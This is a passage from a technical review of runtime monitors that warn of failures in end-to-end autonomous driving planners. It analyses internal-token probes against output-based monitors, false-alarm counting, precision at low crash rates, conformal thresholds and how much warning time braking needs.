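| VAD | Temporal consistency | 13.1% | 81.0% | 28.0% | 72.3% |
| | Probe | 32.0% | 85.3% | 55.9% | 71.3% |

The probe ranks frames better on every planner. On DriveTransformer it also flags twice as many of the frames before a failure, but it catches no more failures. A failure counts as caught if at least one alert comes in the two seconds before it, so extra alerts before the same failure don't raise the total. Each test route contributes at most one failure, and the difference between 49.7% and 50.5% is smaller than a single failure. On VAD, another competing monitor, which tests the plan against alternative traffic movements, caught 73.9%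 of failures, slightly more than either monitor in the table.

The recall figures are somewhat favourable to every monitor because Liang and colleagues chose the 5% thresholds on the test routes. When the thresholds were fixed beforehand, the share of safe frames flagged on new routes ranged from 2.7% to 6.4%.

The comparison was also uneven, because the probe was trained on recorded failures of the same planner. Liang and colleagues describe no such training for the three competing methods, which calculate a risk from the plan, the controls or the predicted traffic. The probe's lead could come from its access to the planner's internal signals or from its training on failures.

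Most of the useful signal comes from the ego vehicle's own tokens. Liang and colleagues retrained the probe on DriveTransformer with different sources:

| Sources | PR-AUC | AUROC | Recall by failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 26.1% | 83.3% | 49.7% |
| Without road users | 25.0% | 81.3% | 50.6% |
| Without ego vehicle | 22.9% | 78.4% | 31.0% |
| Without map | 25.1% | 82.1% | 48.5% |
| Ego vehicle only | 24.5% | 79.5% | 49.5% |
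| Road users only | 23.9% | 81.2% | 39.4% |
| Map only | 19.6% | 78.4% | 37.2% |

With the ego tokens alone, the probe catches almost as many failures as with all three sources together. In a second test, Liang and colleagues kept the trained probe and deleted one source at a time. Deleting the ego tokens cut recall by failure from 68.1% to 41.1% on a new set of routes. Deleting the map tokens changed recall by less than one percentage point.

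This resembles FusionMonitor's ablation, where planning and control messages probably helped at the intersection. It also makes it less clear that a monitor needs internal access, because the ego vehicle's speed and planned path are available without it.

### What a probe's success shows

A successful probe shows that the planner's internal signals contain information about upcoming failures and that a simple function can extract it. A linear probe is stronger evidence for this than a deep network, which could compute much of the answer itself.

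A monitor may not need to read the model's internal signals. In Advani and colleagues' tests on VAD, a monitor that reads only the car's motion, driving command and planned path predicted large planning errors with an AUROC of 92.4%. A probe of the planner's internal planning representation reached 86.8%, and adding the internal signals to the visible ones gave 91.7%.

Planning error is an easy test for a monitor that sees the plan, so Advani and colleagues repeated the comparison on dangers that depend on information hidden from the monitor. For plans that would pass within 1 metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, the internal probe had an AUROC of 70.5% and the visible signals 70.3%. For plans that would touch the edge of the road, the probe had 78.0%, the visible signals 81.8% and the two combined 80.2%. They conclude that researchers should always test whether internal signals improve a strong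 monitor that lacks them. They used small networks on two driving models, so internal signals might still help if combined with the visible ones in a better way.

Neither of the other two studies ran this test in full. RiskMonitor-G, which combines tokens with decoded paths, beats the version that uses tokens alone, so the decoded paths help. Xiong and colleagues call the two kinds of input complementary, but they did not train a version on decoded paths alone. Liang and colleagues did not use the same failures to train a monitor on the planned path and the car's motion. So far, the evidence for internal access comes mostly from comparisons with weaker or untrained monitors.

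The results for the 1-metre danger are also hard to reconcile. On the same planner and recordings, RiskMonitor-T reached an AUROC of 85.1%, while Advani and colleagues got about 70% both from the planning representation and from a model that reads tokens for 32 road users. The labels differ, as one team counts 7.7% of VAD's plans as too close and the other 12.8%. RiskMonitor also covers more road users and is trained differently. It is unclear from the papers which of these differences matters, so the result for the visible signals might also change under RiskMonitor's label.

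A monitor can have a high AUROC because it detects a type of situation rather than the failure itself. When Advani and colleagues tried to predict whether VAD's path would point in the wrong direction, the driving command alone ("left", "right" or "straight") gave an AUROC of 79.5%, because such errors mostly occur in turns. On strongly curved paths, every monitor was close to chance. A monitor like this would raise alerts in many turns but do little to distinguish the ones that are going wrong.

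A successful probe does not show that the planner uses the information the probe reads. To test that, researchers have to change the model's internal numbers and see whether the plan changes. Jeon, Kim and colleagues did this in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), using three driving models that take in vehicle positions instead of camera images. They first trained linear probes to read where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later. They then shifted the model's internal numbers for that vehicle in the direction the probe associates with a different future position, such as one in the ego vehicle's path.

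The ego vehicle's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for one model, 37 of 58 for the second and 40 of 64 for the third. These models therefore often use their predictions of other vehicles when they plan. But Jeon and colleagues read the plan with another probe, so the experiment does not show that the car would have steered differently. The plan did not visibly change in more than a third of cases, so a monitor can read a signal that has no visible effect on the plan.

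The same study suggests a limit on warning time, because a monitor that depends on the planner's prediction of the other vehicle cannot warn before that prediction forms. Before collisions, the signal for the other vehicle was weak and spread out until roughly the last second, when it concentrated near the ego vehicle. This pattern was clearest in a model trained to imitate human driving, because the model trained by trial and error crashed too rarely to give much data. Signs in the ego vehicle's own motion and plan may appear earlier, which would fit the large contribution of the ego tokens in the Structured Representation Probe.

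### Building the signal into the planner

Developers who can retrain the planner do not have to search its numbers for risk afterwards. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, train a planner to produce a map of risk around the car along with its path. Nobody can measure the true risk of a spot on the road, so the training data contains only comparisons. A spot where the ego vehicle and another car would arrive at the same time ranks above one that their paths cross at different times, and that ranks above one that only the other car will occupy. If spot i should be riskier than spot j, the loss is

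ℓ = max(0, γ − (R_i − R_j))

where R is the predicted risk and γ is the margin by which the riskier spot should lead. Tian and colleagues report fewer collisions on Bench2Drive. Their risk map is meant to improve the plan, and they do not test it as an alarm. It also shares the planner's view of the scene, so a missed pedestrian could be missing from the path and the risk map alike.

Some newer driving models also write out their reasoning in words before they produce a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) monitors whether the path matches the manoeuvre that the text describes. A person can read this text, unlike a token, but a path that matches it can still be unsafe. For example, a model that writes "continue straight" and then drives straight into a car it has not detected would pass the check.

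A monitor that reads tokens is harder to attach and maintain than one that reads outputs. To attach RiskMonitor to a new planner, Xiong and colleagues had to find the right numbers in the planner's code and work out its conventions for positions and times. A software update that retrains the planner can change what those numbers represent, and the developer would then probably have to retrain the monitor.

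## How many false alarms does a collision warning cost?

A developer cannot tell from a 5% false-positive rate alone how often the car would react to a false alarm, because researchers can count single frames, longer stretches of driving, separate alarms or whole drives. The same monitor can look useful or nearly useless depending on which of these they count.

### The same 5% in different units

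The Apollo recordings used for EvoEye contain 20 frames per second, so a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of safe frames makes an average of one false flag per second of safe driving. These errors tend to cluster because neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the car would not get a new alarm every second.

A 5% false alarm rate means a very different amount of disturbance for SelfOracle than for EvoEye. Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle on windows of about three seconds, so 5% means about one false alarm a minute. They also left out false alarms in windows straight after another false alarm, since the car would already be responding to the first one.

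Frame counts also don't show how many separate alarms there were. On the highway test set, FusionMonitor wrongly flagged about 2,200 frames, which add up to 110 seconds of alarm in 26 minutes of safe driving. Those frames could be a couple of thousand flickers or a few dozen longer alarms, and a passenger would notice the difference. The results for whole drives narrow the range of possible alarm counts.

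### An alarm that always sounds

Cheng and colleagues also scored every monitor by run, and with K = 1 a single flagged frame is enough to flag the run. The table gives the number of runs for both false-positive targets, calculated from their published percentages and the known total. It also includes a hypothetical alarm that always sounds, for comparison.

| Logical scenario | Monitor | Collisions flagged (5%) | Safe runs flagged (5%) | F1 (5%) | Collisions flagged (1%) | Safe runs flagged (1%) | F1 (1%) |
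|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway cut-in (25 collisions, 50 safe runs) | FusionMonitor | 25 | 42 | 54.3% | 21 | 30 | 55.3% |
| | Autoencoder | 24 | 50 | 48.5% | 13 | 43 | 32.1% |
| | TTC | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| | RSS | 3 | 7 | 17.1% | 3 | 7 | 17.1% |
| | Always on | 25 | 50 | 50.0% | 25 | 50 | 50.0% |
| Unprotected intersection (99 collisions, 33 safe runs) | FusionMonitor | 98 | 26 | 87.9% | 64 | 4 | 76.6% |
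| | Autoencoder | 82 | 32 | 77.0% | 50 | 13 | 61.7% |
| | TTC | 99 | 33 | 85.7% | 74 | 29 | 73.3% |
| | RSS | 32 | 8 | 46.0% | 32 | 8 | 46.0% |
| | Always on | 99 | 33 | 85.7% | 99 | 33 | 85.7% |

At the 5% target, FusionMonitor caught every highway collision, but it also raised an alert in 42 of the 50 runs that ended safely. Its F1-score exceeded that of an always-on alarm by only 4.3 points on the highway and 2.2 points at the intersection. TTC had perfect recall at the intersection because it flagged all 132 runs, as an always-on alarm would.

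FusionMonitor flagged 84% of the safe highway runs. An alarm that went off at random in 84% of all runs would catch 21 of the 25 collisions, and FusionMonitor caught all 25. At the intersection, a random alarm matched to FusionMonitor's false alarm rate there would catch 78 collisions, and FusionMonitor caught 98.

The 1% target gives a much better result at the intersection. FusionMonitor caught 64 collisions while flagging only 4 of the 33 safe runs. Flagging the same share of all runs at random would catch 12 collisions on average. Yet FusionMonitor's F1-score fell from 87.9% to 76.6%, below that of the always-on alarm. F1 doesn't count safe runs in which the monitor stays silent, and three quarters of the intersection runs end in a collision, so a monitor can score high by sounding in almost every run. A developer who chose the threshold by F1 would pick the setting that raises false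 alarms in 26 of the 33 safe runs.

The stricter threshold helped less on the highway. FusionMonitor still flagged 30 of the 50 safe runs and now missed four collisions. Its AUROC for ranking whole runs was 63.2% there, compared with 83.6% at the intersection. The autoencoder's was 26.2% on the highway, so safe runs usually got higher scores than runs with a collision. Run length may explain this, because if a run stops at the crash, a safe run is longer and has more chances to produce one high score.

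Cheng and colleagues recognize that stray alerts inflate the run-level recall of some baselines. RSS, for example, flagged three highway collisions even though every frame it flagged was safe. The same objection applies to FusionMonitor at the 5% target, but its frame-level results show real predictive skill, which RSS did not show on the highway.

The 42 alerts in 26 minutes of safe driving amount to at least one false alarm every 37 seconds. The true rate could be higher, because a run can contain several alarms and the runs that end in a collision also contain safe driving. However, some of the 42 alerts may have been reasonable warnings of near misses, and a monitor would probably raise fewer on a quiet road.

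### Requiring several alerts in a row

A common remedy is to ignore an alert until it has lasted several frames. Cheng and colleagues tested this with K = 3, which requires three flagged frames in a row. The counts below come from the same arithmetic. Each cell gives the collisions flagged and then the safe runs flagged.

| Logical scenario | Monitor | 5% target, K = 1 | 5% target, K = 3 | 1% target, K = 1 | 1% target, K = 3 |
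|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway cut-in | FusionMonitor | 25 / 42 | 25 / 39 | 21 / 30 | 16 / 19 |
| | Autoencoder | 24 / 50 | 18 / 43 | 13 / 43 | 4 / 21 |
| | TTC | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| | RSS | 3 / 7 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 7 | 1 / 3 |
| Unprotected intersection | FusionMonitor | 98 / 26 | 91 / 18 | 64 / 4 | 55 / 2 |
| | Autoencoder | 82 / 32 | 63 / 17 | 50 / 13 | 24 / 8 |
| | TTC | 99 / 33 | 99 / 33 | 74 / 29 | 47 / 21 |
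| | RSS | 32 / 8 | 22 / 7 | 32 / 8 | 22 / 7 |

Of the 50 safe highway runs, 39 contained at least three false frames in a row. The rule would remove most false frames if they were independent of each other. FusionMonitor wrongly flagged 7% of the safe highway frames, so the chance of three independent errors in a row would be 0.07³, or about 0.03%. With an average of 434 frames per highway run, roughly one safe run in eight would then contain such a streak.

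The false alarms last because consecutive inputs overlap. FusionMonitor reads five frames at a time, and consecutive scores share four of them, so whatever causes a false alarm will usually cause another a twentieth of a second later. Cheng and colleagues take the monitor's stable recall from K = 1 to K = 3 as a sign that its correct warnings persist, but its false warnings on the highway persist almost as well.

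The rule is more useful at the intersection. With the 5% target, it removed the alert from 8 of the 26 disturbed safe runs but led to 7 more missed collisions. Tightening the threshold to 1% while keeping K = 1 removed the alert from 22 runs but led to 34 more missed collisions. The better choice depends on how the developer weighs a missed collision against a false alarm.

Requiring a longer streak of alerts would filter out more false alarms but delay the warning further. Three frames delay it by only a tenth of a second, whereas a full second of unbroken alerts would use up a third of the three-second horizon.

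### Thresholds that drift

All these counts depend on a threshold that someone fixed beforehand, and the false-positive rate it produces can differ from the one the developer asked for. The published precision and recall imply these rates on EvoEye's test sets:

| Monitor | Highway, 5% target | Highway, 1% target | Intersection, 5% target | Intersection, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FusionMonitor | 7.0% | 1.9% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
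| Autoencoder | 7.3% | 1.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| TTC | no alerts | no alerts | 6.0% | 1.4% |

The test runs came from the same parameter ranges as the validation runs, so the traffic had not changed. The likely cause is the small validation set. It contained about 10,000 safe highway frames, and 1% of those is 100 frames, or five seconds of driving. One unusual run can supply most of those frames and move the threshold.

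More validation data would fix this part of the problem, and it would be easy to collect because measuring false alarms requires only safe driving.

An alarm threshold set for a target false-alarm rate can miss that target when conditions change. Stocco and colleagues fitted SelfOracle's thresholds to sunny laps, and in changed weather the best autoencoder's false-alarm rate was more than twice the 5% target. With a 1% target, the rate was 5.2%.

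New roads have a similar effect, even when the weather stays the same. Liang and colleagues fixed the alert threshold of the Structured Representation Probe on one set of simulated routes and applied it to two others. For the planner DriveTransformer, the same threshold flagged 6.4% of the safe frames on one set and 2.9% on the other. For UniAD, the rates were 5.5% and 5.6%, so a developer cannot assume that drift will always be large or go in one direction.

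Xiong and colleagues found that the best threshold for RiskMonitor-G ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 across five groups of scenes in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders camera images of staged dangerous encounters. For each group, they chose the threshold that maximized recall minus false-positive rate, which is zero for an alarm that always sounds. Each group had its own trained copy of the monitor, which accounts for some of the spread, but a threshold copied from one group to another could still have been far from the best choice.

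### Counting alarms per minute

Xiong and colleagues also provide the most practical count, separate false alarms per minute of driving. As in their other tests on nuScenes, a plan is dangerous if it would pass within 1 metre of a road user. An unbroken series of flagged plans counts as one alarm, which is false if no dangerous plan occurs during it or in the three seconds after it. An unbroken series of dangerous plans counts as one episode, which the monitor detects if an alarm occurs during it or in the three seconds before it.

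They then set every monitor to the same false-alarm rate and compared the share of episodes each detected. Each cell gives RiskMonitor-G first and the hand-written overlap rule second.

| False alarms | UniAD | VAD | GenAD | SparseDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 2 minutes | 52.7% / 38.7% | 33.6% / 31.3% | 47.8% / 42.6% | 54.0% / 44.2% |
| One a minute | 68.8% / 67.7% | 45.5% / 45.5% | 68.7% / 60.0% | 58.4% / 66.4% |
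| One every 30 seconds | 83.9% / 75.1% | 70.9% / 48.1% | 77.4% / 67.2% | 73.4% / 70.0% |

The learned monitor's advantage looks smaller here than in the frame-level results. It detected significantly more episodes than the rule at only four of the twelve settings, three of them at the highest false-alarm rate. At one false alarm a minute, the rule matched the learned monitor on VAD and detected more episodes on SparseDrive, though that difference could be due to chance. Above about that rate, the rule has no non-zero scores left to trigger alarms, while the learned monitor can still detect more episodes.

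None of the false-alarm rates in the table would suit a car in daily use. Xiong and colleagues counted a new dangerous episode every 26 to 45 seconds, so even the strictest setting gives one false alarm for every three to five episodes. They say a deployed monitor might need a rate such as one false alarm an hour. The nuScenes validation set cannot be used to measure a rate that low because it contains only 50 minutes of driving, in 20-second scenes.

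Counting alarms can also understate how annoying a monitor is, because an alarm that never stops counts only once per scene, or at most three times a minute. Lowering the threshold can therefore reduce the number of false alarms by joining them. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by lowering the threshold only until the false-alarm rate is about to exceed the limit for the first time. A developer could also report the total time the alarm sounds.

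### Why precision falls when crashes are rare

Every precision figure so far comes from data in which danger is common. Bayes' rule shows what happens to the same monitor when danger becomes rarer. If p is the share of unsafe frames, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

For FusionMonitor at the intersection, r is 64.8% and f is 4.8% at the 5% target, and r is 25.2% and f is 0.7% at the 1% target. If only p changes, precision changes as follows:

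| Share of unsafe frames | Precision, 5% target | Precision, 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 15.3% (the test set) | 71% | 86% |
| 1% | 12% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 3.4% |

RiskMonitor-G's results show the effect. At 50% recall on UniAD's plans, its precision was 63.1% on nuScenes, where 8.1% of the plans were dangerous, and 95.0% in NeuroNCAP, where half were dangerous. Its AUROC, which does not depend on the share of dangerous plans, was slightly lower in NeuroNCAP.

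Changing the labels alone can raise the area under the precision-recall curve. Liang and colleagues kept their probe for DriveTransformer fixed but labelled the last three seconds before a failure as unsafe, instead of only the last second. The area rose from 17.6% to 31.5% because there were more unsafe frames to find, even though the probe ranked frames slightly less well under the new labels, with AUROC falling from 85.6% to 80.3%.

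On public roads, p is far smaller than in any of these tests. As an illustration, if a car had one collision per million kilometres and averaged 50 km/h, it would drive for 20,000 hours per collision. Only the last three seconds before the collision count as unsafe, so one frame in 24 million would be unsafe. With FusionMonitor's intersection figures, one flagged frame in 1.8 million would actually be unsafe at the 5% target, and one in about 690,000 at the 1% target.

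This calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same on ordinary roads, which is unlikely. A car has nobody close to it much of the time, and the false-positive rate at those times could be far below 5%. But even if the rate were a thousand times lower, almost every alert would still be false, so a precision of 71% in a simulator where crashes are common does not indicate the precision a passenger would experience.

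At the same illustrative crash rate, a practical limit of one false alarm an hour would mean 20,000 false alarms for every collision. If the monitor caught half of the collisions, there would be 40,000 false alarms for each collision it caught.

A developer can measure false-alarm rates without waiting for crashes. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, three hours of driving without one are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one an hour. Showing that the rate is below one in 20,000 hours takes 60,000 hours without a false alarm. A fleet of 1,000 cars could log those hours if each car drove for 60, with the monitor running silently in the background.

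### When a false alarm is worth its price

Forty thousand false alarms for one caught collision could be a bargain or a disaster, depending on what the car does each time. Let B be the harm that a reaction prevents when the alert is right, and C the harm it causes when the alert is wrong. If s is the true probability that the alert is right, reacting pays when

s · B > (1 − s) · C, or s > C / (B + C)

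If preventing the collision does 1,000 times as much good as a needless reaction does harm, the car should react to any risk above about 0.1%. A mild reaction that does almost no harm could have a very low threshold.

Hard braking needs a much higher threshold because it can cause a rear-end collision. In the example with 40,000 false alarms for each correct alert, if every correct alert prevented a crash and just one needless braking in 40,000 caused one, the monitor would cause as many crashes as it prevented. The formula also needs a true probability, and FusionMonitor's score may not be one.

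Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, measure the effect of false alarms by lost availability, the time during which the car cannot use a working component. Their monitors predict when a camera-based object detector will miss something, using conditions such as weather, time of day and image brightness. For each monitor, they measured the share of images with a hazard that it flagged, the share with a hazard that it missed, and the share that it flagged unnecessarily. The hazard in their test was a stopped car ahead that the detector overlooked, which happened in roughly 0.5% of the images.

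A neural network caught about 85% of these hazards but needlessly flagged 77% of all images. Random guessing caught about 40% and needlessly flagged 43%. The monitor that Salvi and colleagues propose, which uses readable rules learned from data, needlessly flagged only 3.2% but caught none of the hazards. They recommend it for its few false alarms, but switching it off would have been just as safe and raised no false alarms. The test contained only about a dozen hazards, too few to rank the monitors reliably. It does show that a monitor can have few false alarms and still be useless. Comparing a monitor with random guessing can reveal this failure as well as the opposite one, an alarm that always sounds.

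### Putting a limit on missed collisions

Developers usually choose the threshold to limit false alarms and accept whatever miss rate results. If they would rather limit misses and accept the resulting false alarm rate, conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting limits on errors, provides a simple way to choose the threshold.

The developer takes n recorded collisions that the monitor did not train on and notes the monitor's highest score in the three seconds before each one. The developer then sorts these n scores and uses the k-th lowest as the alert threshold. If the next collision comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the order. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most

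k / (n + 1)

EvoEye's validation set for the intersection contains 35 collisions. Setting the threshold at the lowest of their scores limits the chance of missing the next collision to 1 in 36, or 2.8%. Setting it at the third-lowest score raises that limit to 8.3%. The highway validation set has only 6 collisions, so the lowest possible limit is 1 in 7, or 14%. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 collisions.

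These limits hold on average over the sets of recorded collisions a developer might collect, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that misses more collisions than the limit allows. They also don't limit false alarms. If one of the 35 collisions had a score close to zero, using the lowest score as the threshold would flag nearly every frame and still meet the limit on misses. The developer still has to measure the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold and decide whether it is tolerable.

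A perfect result on a small test set needs the same caution. FusionMonitor flagged all 25 highway collisions at the 5% target, but a monitor that misses 11% of such collisions would still catch all 25 about one time in twenty. Both calculations assume that future collisions resemble the recorded ones. That may not hold after a software update or in a city with different traffic, and if it doesn't, the limit no longer applies.

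## How early must a warning come, and what can the car do with it?

A warning is early enough if the car can complete its reaction before the impact. At 20 m/s, a car braking at 8 m/s², roughly an emergency stop on a dry road, needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. At a gentler 3 m/s², it needs 6.7 seconds and 67 metres.

The warning can be shorter than the stopping time. Warning time runs until the moment of impact without any braking, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. For a stationary obstacle, the shortest sufficient warning is

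w = ρ + v / (2b)

where ρ is the delay before the brakes act, v is the car's speed and b is its braking. With a delay of half a second, this gives:

| Speed | Braking at 8 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1.1 s | 2.2 s |
| 20 m/s | 1.8 s | 3.8 s |
| 30 m/s | 2.4 s | 5.5 s |

If the obstacle is a car moving steadily in the same direction, v is the closing speed, so a shorter warning is enough. With an oncoming car, braking alone may not help, because the other car keeps coming after the ego vehicle has stopped.

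Cheng and colleagues report these median warning times on the Apollo recordings:

| Logical scenario | Monitor | Collisions flagged | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway cut-in | FusionMonitor | 25 of 25 | 4.2 s |
| Unprotected intersection | FusionMonitor | 98 of 99 | 2.8 s |
| | Autoencoder | 82 of 99 | 3.7 s |
| | TTC | 99 of 99 | 1.1 s |

At the intersection, a 2.8-second warning would be enough for a gentle stop from 10 m/s or a hard stop from 20 m/s. TTC's 1.1-second warning would barely allow a hard stop from 10 m/s. The comparison is rough because Apollo may already have been braking before some of these crashes, in which case reacting to the warning would help less.

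### Warnings longer than the horizon

FusionMonitor learns to flag only the last three seconds before a collision, yet its median warning time is 4.2 seconds. Cheng and colleagues do not define warning time, but they most likely measured it from the first flagged frame of each run. The numbers of flagged collisions match their run-level results for K = 1 at the 5% target, where one flagged frame anywhere in a run is enough to flag the whole run.

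The median of the 25 highway warning times is 4.2 seconds, so in at least 13 runs the first alert came at least that long before the impact, on a frame labelled safe. Such an alert counts as a false alarm in the frame-level results but as a success in the warning-time results.

Some of these alerts may have been good warnings that came too early for the label to count. Cheng and colleagues illustrate their later training with one highway case in which the retrained monitor raises the alarm about five seconds before the crash. They present this as an improvement, although their label treats that moment as safe.

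A monitor can also gain warning time by raising too many alarms. Suppose a crash happens 20 seconds into a run, and a monitor raises alarms at random, on average once every 10 seconds. It would flag 86% of such crashes. In half of all runs, its first alarm would come within the first seven seconds, which would count as a warning of at least 13 seconds. Whether FusionMonitor's 4.2 seconds is better than chance depends partly on how long the highway runs last before the crash, which Cheng and colleagues do not report.

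At the intersection, the autoencoder's median warning is almost a second longer than FusionMonitor's, but the autoencoder also flagged 32 of the 33 safe runs. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a longer warning is not always better, since a very early alert may come before there is good evidence of danger. FusionMonitor's median of 2.8 seconds is easier to trust than its highway figure, because at least 49 of its 98 first alerts must have fallen within the three-second window.

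A median warning time also doesn't show how many alerts come too late. A developer whose car needs 1.8 seconds of warning would learn more from the share of collisions predicted at least that early, along with the false-alarm rate at the same alert threshold.

### A measure that penalizes misses

Liang and colleagues use a stricter measure, which they call penalized lead time. They look only at a fixed window before each failure and find the earliest alert in it. If that alert comes at time t_alert and the failure at t_fail, the warning time is

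Δ = t_fail − t_alert

A failure with no alert in the window gets Δ = 0, even if an alert sounded 10 seconds early. The final score averages Δ over all failures, so missing the hard ones lowers it.

With a two-second window and at most 5% of safe frames flagged, the Structured Representation Probe gave an average of 0.70 seconds' warning on DriveTransformer, 1.12 on UniAD and 1.23 on VAD. Temporal consistency, the competing monitor that tracks changes in the plan and controls, gave 0.63, 0.77 and 1.16 seconds. On DriveTransformer, each monitor caught about half of the failures, so the probe's small advantage came from earlier alerts.

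These averages count each missed failure as zero warning, so dividing them by the share of failures caught gives the approximate average warning for a caught failure. The next table shows the results for the probe with three scoring windows. Liang and colleagues used a two-second window for training in all three cases.

| Planner | Window | Failures caught | Penalized lead time | Average warning when caught |
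|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 1 s | 43.7% | 0.38 s | 0.9 s |
| | 2 s | 49.7% | 0.70 s | 1.4 s |
| | 3 s | 55.6% | 0.98 s | 1.8 s |
| UniAD | 1 s | 63.5% | 0.54 s | 0.9 s |
| | 2 s | 72.5% | 1.12 s | 1.6 s |
| | 3 s | 80.4% | 1.71 s | 2.1 s |
| VAD | 1 s | 64.3% | 0.56 s | 0.9 s |
| | 2 s | 71.3% | 1.23 s | 1.7 s |
| | 3 s | 71.1% | 1.67 s | 2.4 s |

The same probe's reported warning time more than doubles when the window is lengthened from one second to three. With the one-second window, warnings for caught failures were almost as long as the measure allows, so many of those alarms were probably already on when the window opened. Penalized lead times should therefore be compared only when the windows are the same length.

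The measure does not penalize false alarms either. An alarm that always sounds would get the maximum score, two seconds for a two-second window. The warning time therefore means little without a limit on the share of safe frames flagged, which Liang and colleagues impose.

In their results, warnings came earlier on routes where the car collided with a fixed object or broke a traffic rule than on routes where it collided with a moving road user. A guardrail is visible long before the car reaches it, but another driver can create a conflict in a second.

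### Choosing the horizon

The prediction horizon should cover at least the time the car needs to react. With a half-second delay, a three-second warning lets the car start braking 2.5 seconds before the predicted collision. To stop before hitting a stationary obstacle, it must then brake at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s, or at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s. A three-second horizon that suits a city junction can therefore require hard braking on a motorway.

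Cheng and colleagues base their three-second horizon partly on a study of seat belts that tighten just before a crash. Such a belt can help with a much shorter warning than a braking system needs. The right horizon depends on the reaction an alert triggers, but Cheng and colleagues do not connect their alerts to any reaction.

A longer horizon makes prediction harder because other road users have more time to change what they do. It also adds training frames in which the danger may not yet be visible. When Liang and colleagues varied the training window, the effect differed between planners. The probe for DriveTransformer ranked frames less well with the longest window, the one for UniAD generally did best near two seconds, and the one for VAD hardly changed. A developer would therefore have to test several horizons on their own planner.

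### Warnings half a minute ahead

Some monitors have no fixed horizon. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a system will stay safe for the rest of its run. They designed the method mainly for software agents based on large language models, but it needs only a sequence of observed states, so they also tested it on Apollo.

ProbGuard first reduces each moment of a drive to a list of true-or-false statements about, for example, the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the colour of the traffic light. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often one state follows another in recorded drives. If state A occurred 200 times and state B came next 30 of those times, the estimated probability of moving from A to B is 15%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the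 current one.

In an invented example, a car in the state "clear road" arrives safely with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets close to another vehicle. From "close", it returns to "clear road" with probability 0.6 and otherwise crashes. If x is the probability of staying safe from "clear road" and y the probability from "close", then

x = 0.8 + 0.2y and y = 0.6x

so x is about 0.91 and y about 0.55. ProbGuard raises an alert when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.5, it would stay silent in both states. With θ = 0.7, it would raise the alert once the car gets close, and with θ = 0.95 it would do so while the road was still clear.

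Traffic rules often include a deadline, so ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state. One rule requires the car to stop within 10 seconds when there is a yellow light and a stop line ahead. The countdown starts when both conditions hold, and the car breaks the rule if it hasn't stopped when the countdown ends. An alert when the countdown starts would therefore count as a 10-second warning.

The table gives average warning times in seconds for seven scenarios, with REDriver's times for comparison. REDriver is a monitor that checks Apollo's plan against traffic law, and the table shows its results at the most sensitive of its three settings.

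| Violation | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | REDriver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, scenario 2 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| Collision, scenario 3 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Red light, scenario 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Red light, scenario 5 | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| Collision, scenario 6 | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
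| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Wang and colleagues report a detection rate of 100%, because every warning came before the violation. That count includes a warning that came only a hundredth of a second before, in which time a car at 20 m/s travels 20 centimetres.

The longest reported warning at a threshold without false alarms is 15.84 seconds. That threshold must be 0.3, since the longest warning at 0.5 is 23.02 seconds. The 38.66-second warning comes from one collision scenario at θ = 0.7, where an alert means only that the estimated risk of a violation is above 30%. If the model's probabilities are right, up to 70% of the alerts raised when that risk is just above 30% would come before drives that end safely.

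A car at 20 m/s covers more than 770 metres in 38.66 seconds. That early, the monitor is unlikely to be reacting to the manoeuvre that causes the crash. Wang and colleagues built each Markov chain from 30 recordings of a single scenario, and they chose scenarios known to produce violations. An early state that looks harmless can then get a high risk estimate because most recordings that pass through it end in a violation, even though the same state would usually not lead to one on an ordinary road.

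With enough recordings, ProbGuard can guarantee that its estimate is probably close to the true value. Wang and colleagues say that 30 recordings are far too few for that guarantee, and that they wanted to test whether the warnings would be useful with little data. Each ProbGuard check takes about 100 milliseconds, a full control cycle in their Apollo set-up, whereas FusionMonitor takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

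A warning half a minute ahead could still justify a mild precaution, such as a lower speed or a larger gap, but not an emergency stop.

### Braking on RiskMonitor's alerts

Warning time is useful only if the reaction prevents the crash. Xiong and colleagues tested this for UniAD in NeuroNCAP, the simulator that stages dangerous encounters. At the first alert, the planner's output changed to a stop. The car then braked in proportion to its speed, at no more than 6 m/s², and kept the brake on until the end of the run. Such a stop takes about 35 metres from 20 m/s.

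They ran 1,000 encounters with each monitor: 500 with a stationary obstacle, 250 with an oncoming vehicle and 250 with one approaching from the side. Each monitor scored only scenes it had not trained on. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Encounter | UniAD alone | With overlap rule | With RiskMonitor-T | With RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
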